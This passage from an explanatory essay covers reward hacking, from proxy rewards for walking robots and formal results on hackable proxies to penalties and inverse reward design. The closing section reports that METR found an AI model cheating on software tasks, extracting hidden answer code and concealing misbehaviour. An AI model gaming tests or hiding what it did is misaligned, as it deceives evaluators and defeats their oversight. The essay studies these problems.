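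In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much. When the rooms are equally valuable, leaving some out is harmless only if they are together worth no more than one included room. A speed reward that omits falls fails a similar test if a fall matters more to the designer than a small gain in speed.

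Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same result holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum.

The requirement is strict because, when a robot can choose between gaits at random, it matters how much better one gait is than another. Suppose the designer values the three sound gaits at 0, 0.9 and 1, because anything faster than a slow walk is almost equally good. Speed still ranks them correctly. But a robot that uses the fastest gait in 51 per cent of episodes and the slowest in the rest averages 1.01 metres per second, slightly more than the middle gait, while its average value to the designer is 0.51, compared with 0.9 for the middle gait.

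Skalse and colleagues state that for any finite set of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that does not exactly match the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this theorem. It requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so a proxy cannot partially match the true ranking.

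Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to encounter them. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety for almost any simplified reward, but it does not show that a particular robot will learn to slide.

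### More capable agents

Whether a program finds the bad behaviour depends partly on how powerful it is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on each proxy, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the results with a separate true reward.

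Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew.

In one traffic task, the program controlled some of the cars, including one joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars would all travel at 18 metres per second after a merge. If one car stays parked and the other 19 travel at 20, the average rises to 19, even though the parked car never arrives.

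In the COVID-19 task, the true reward covered public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues judged that restricting people so early would be politically costly.

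The researchers also used training time as a measure of capability. In Riverraid, their proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Yet they list this proxy among the four that were harmless when only network size varied. A proxy that looks safe after one amount of training may therefore fail after more.

Pan and colleagues built the proxies to study misspecification, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. None of their tasks involved a walking robot. Skalse and colleagues mention a closer case: Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel. It outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator, so better optimisation can still produce strange behaviour on a reward that researchers have used for years.

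Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where its chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one was below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Proxies that hold only under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in behaviour they have seen or imagined. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, and require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

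Suppose the base policy uses each of the three sound gaits 33 per cent of the time and slides 1 per cent of the time. The correlation between speed and value is then about 0.91, so speed looks like a very good proxy. It is still hackable, because a policy that maximises speed always slides and has a value of 0, while the base policy's average value is 0.99.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that stays within situations the base policy can reach:

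true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The term χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, one divides the new policy's frequency of each situation by the base policy's frequency, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. Treating each gait as a single situation gives these results:

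| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 1.5 m/s gait | 1.19 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| Always the slide | 1.91 | 99 | −2.50 | −2.37 |

The slide gains more on the proxy than the fast gait does, but it is so rare under the base policy that the penalty outweighs the gain. A program that maximises the proxy minus this penalty would therefore produce the fast gait.

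Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on three of Pan and colleagues' settings and two other tasks. In one of these, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear to be watered. In the other, a language model answers questions, with a small learned reward as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better:

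| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy on every task, while those trained with the penalty did better. The size of the improvement varied. In the COVID-19 task it was slight, and the penalised policy stayed far below the one trained on the true reward. The table reports the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength that way.

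For a walking robot, the method needs a base policy that already walks acceptably. It also discourages good movements that the base policy rarely makes, just as a style reward discourages good movements that are rare in the recordings it was learned from.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy reward itself and proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimal for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

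### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to stop taking the formula literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment:

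P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their test task, a robot crosses a grid towards a target. The training maps contain dirt and grass, and the designer writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass. The test maps also contain lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive through the lava.

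Suppose the robot considers two possible true rewards, one with no penalty for lava and one with a penalty of 10. Both lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other. The robot then chooses the route with the highest worst-case return across the plausible rewards, which goes around the lava.

In the experiments, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, though it did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that could recognize only the familiar terrains. The worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unexpected things that would be good, such as a pot of gold the designer never mentioned.

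The method corrects for situations the designer never considered, so it is less suited to falls and flips in the standard walking tasks. Lava is absent from the training maps, but a HalfCheetah can flip over in the same simulator for which the designer wrote the reward. If sliding on its back earned the most reward there, the method would treat this as evidence that the designer wanted sliding, and would not correct the designer's mistake about which behaviour scores highest.

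*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several rewards, each written for a different environment, and infers one true reward from all of them. For example, a designer could write one reward for flat ground and another for stairs without having to find weights that suit both.

### Where the argument fails

#### The omitted thing may not matter

A strange gait is not a mistake if the designer wanted only speed. If a robot only has to cross a room quickly, the slide at 1.8 metres per second is the best of the four movements. The upside-down hexapod was likewise a valid solution in a search for gaits with no foot contact.

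The two studies of glucose control show that the same behavior can count as a failure or a success depending on which goal is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues use the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. They put an emergency visit at $1350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4200 units. Their larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, which they count as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues use health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin, so by their standard, spending more on insulin to protect the patient could be a success.

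#### There may be no trade-off

Leaving an event out of a proxy objective does no harm if no behaviour can gain from the omission. In another Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose too.

The environment, as well as the reward formula, affects whether a trade-off exists. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned this on a track with a different layout. They also describe StarCraft II programs that earned reward for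 damaging enemy units. When the units had shields that recover, the programs repeatedly damaged the shields and let them recover instead of destroying the units. A designer therefore has to recheck a reward whenever the simulator changes.

A proxy can also fail when it includes the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that gives a large amount, M, for the final goal and a small amount for an intermediate step. In its example, a program can average M/20 per time step by staying at the intermediate step. Reaching the final goal gives a larger immediate reward but leads to a very long period with little reward, so the average is lower. A robot arm has a similar incentive to hover beside a cube instead of lifting it if lifting is rewarded only briefly.

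#### Disagreement may not affect the trained robot

The human and scripted labels in Kim and colleagues' study covered random segments, many of which a well-trained robot would never produce. Suppose the belly slide reaches only 0.8 metres per second. A speed reward still ranks it above the 0.5 gait, so one of the six pairs (17 per cent) is wrong. But the highest-scoring movement is now the sound gait at 1.5. The reward misranks a larger share of pairs here than in the example with 99 sound gaits and a fast slide, yet training on it gives a good result.

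#### The published cases are a selection

Researchers report surprising results, such as robots that slide on their hips, but rarely write up a robot that learned to walk as expected. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes chosen for unexpected behaviour, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. Such a collection can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the uneventful training runs.

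### How far the lesson carries to current AI systems

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data have not solved the problem and can make it worse. The closest parallel to the robot cases is a program that gets credit for passing tests that do not check how it passed.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

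METR summarises performance as a 50 per cent time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article, explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
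| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Even with the usual rule, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

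A score based only on whether the tests passed can rate a cheating run as highly as an honest one, just as a speed reward can rate a sliding robot as highly as a running one. The case supports this narrow version of the lesson. METR's usual rule works like a hand-written penalty that applies only to the cheating METR detects.

The analogy only weakly explains why the model cheats. The robots in the earlier cases trained directly on the flawed reward, whereas METR tested a finished model and does not trace the cheating to any particular training reward. Some of the model's strategies also broke a task's stated rules, whereas a HalfCheetah is given no instructions. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, which cannot happen with a policy whose only inputs are joint angles and speeds. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, which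 a missing term in a walking reward does little to explain.
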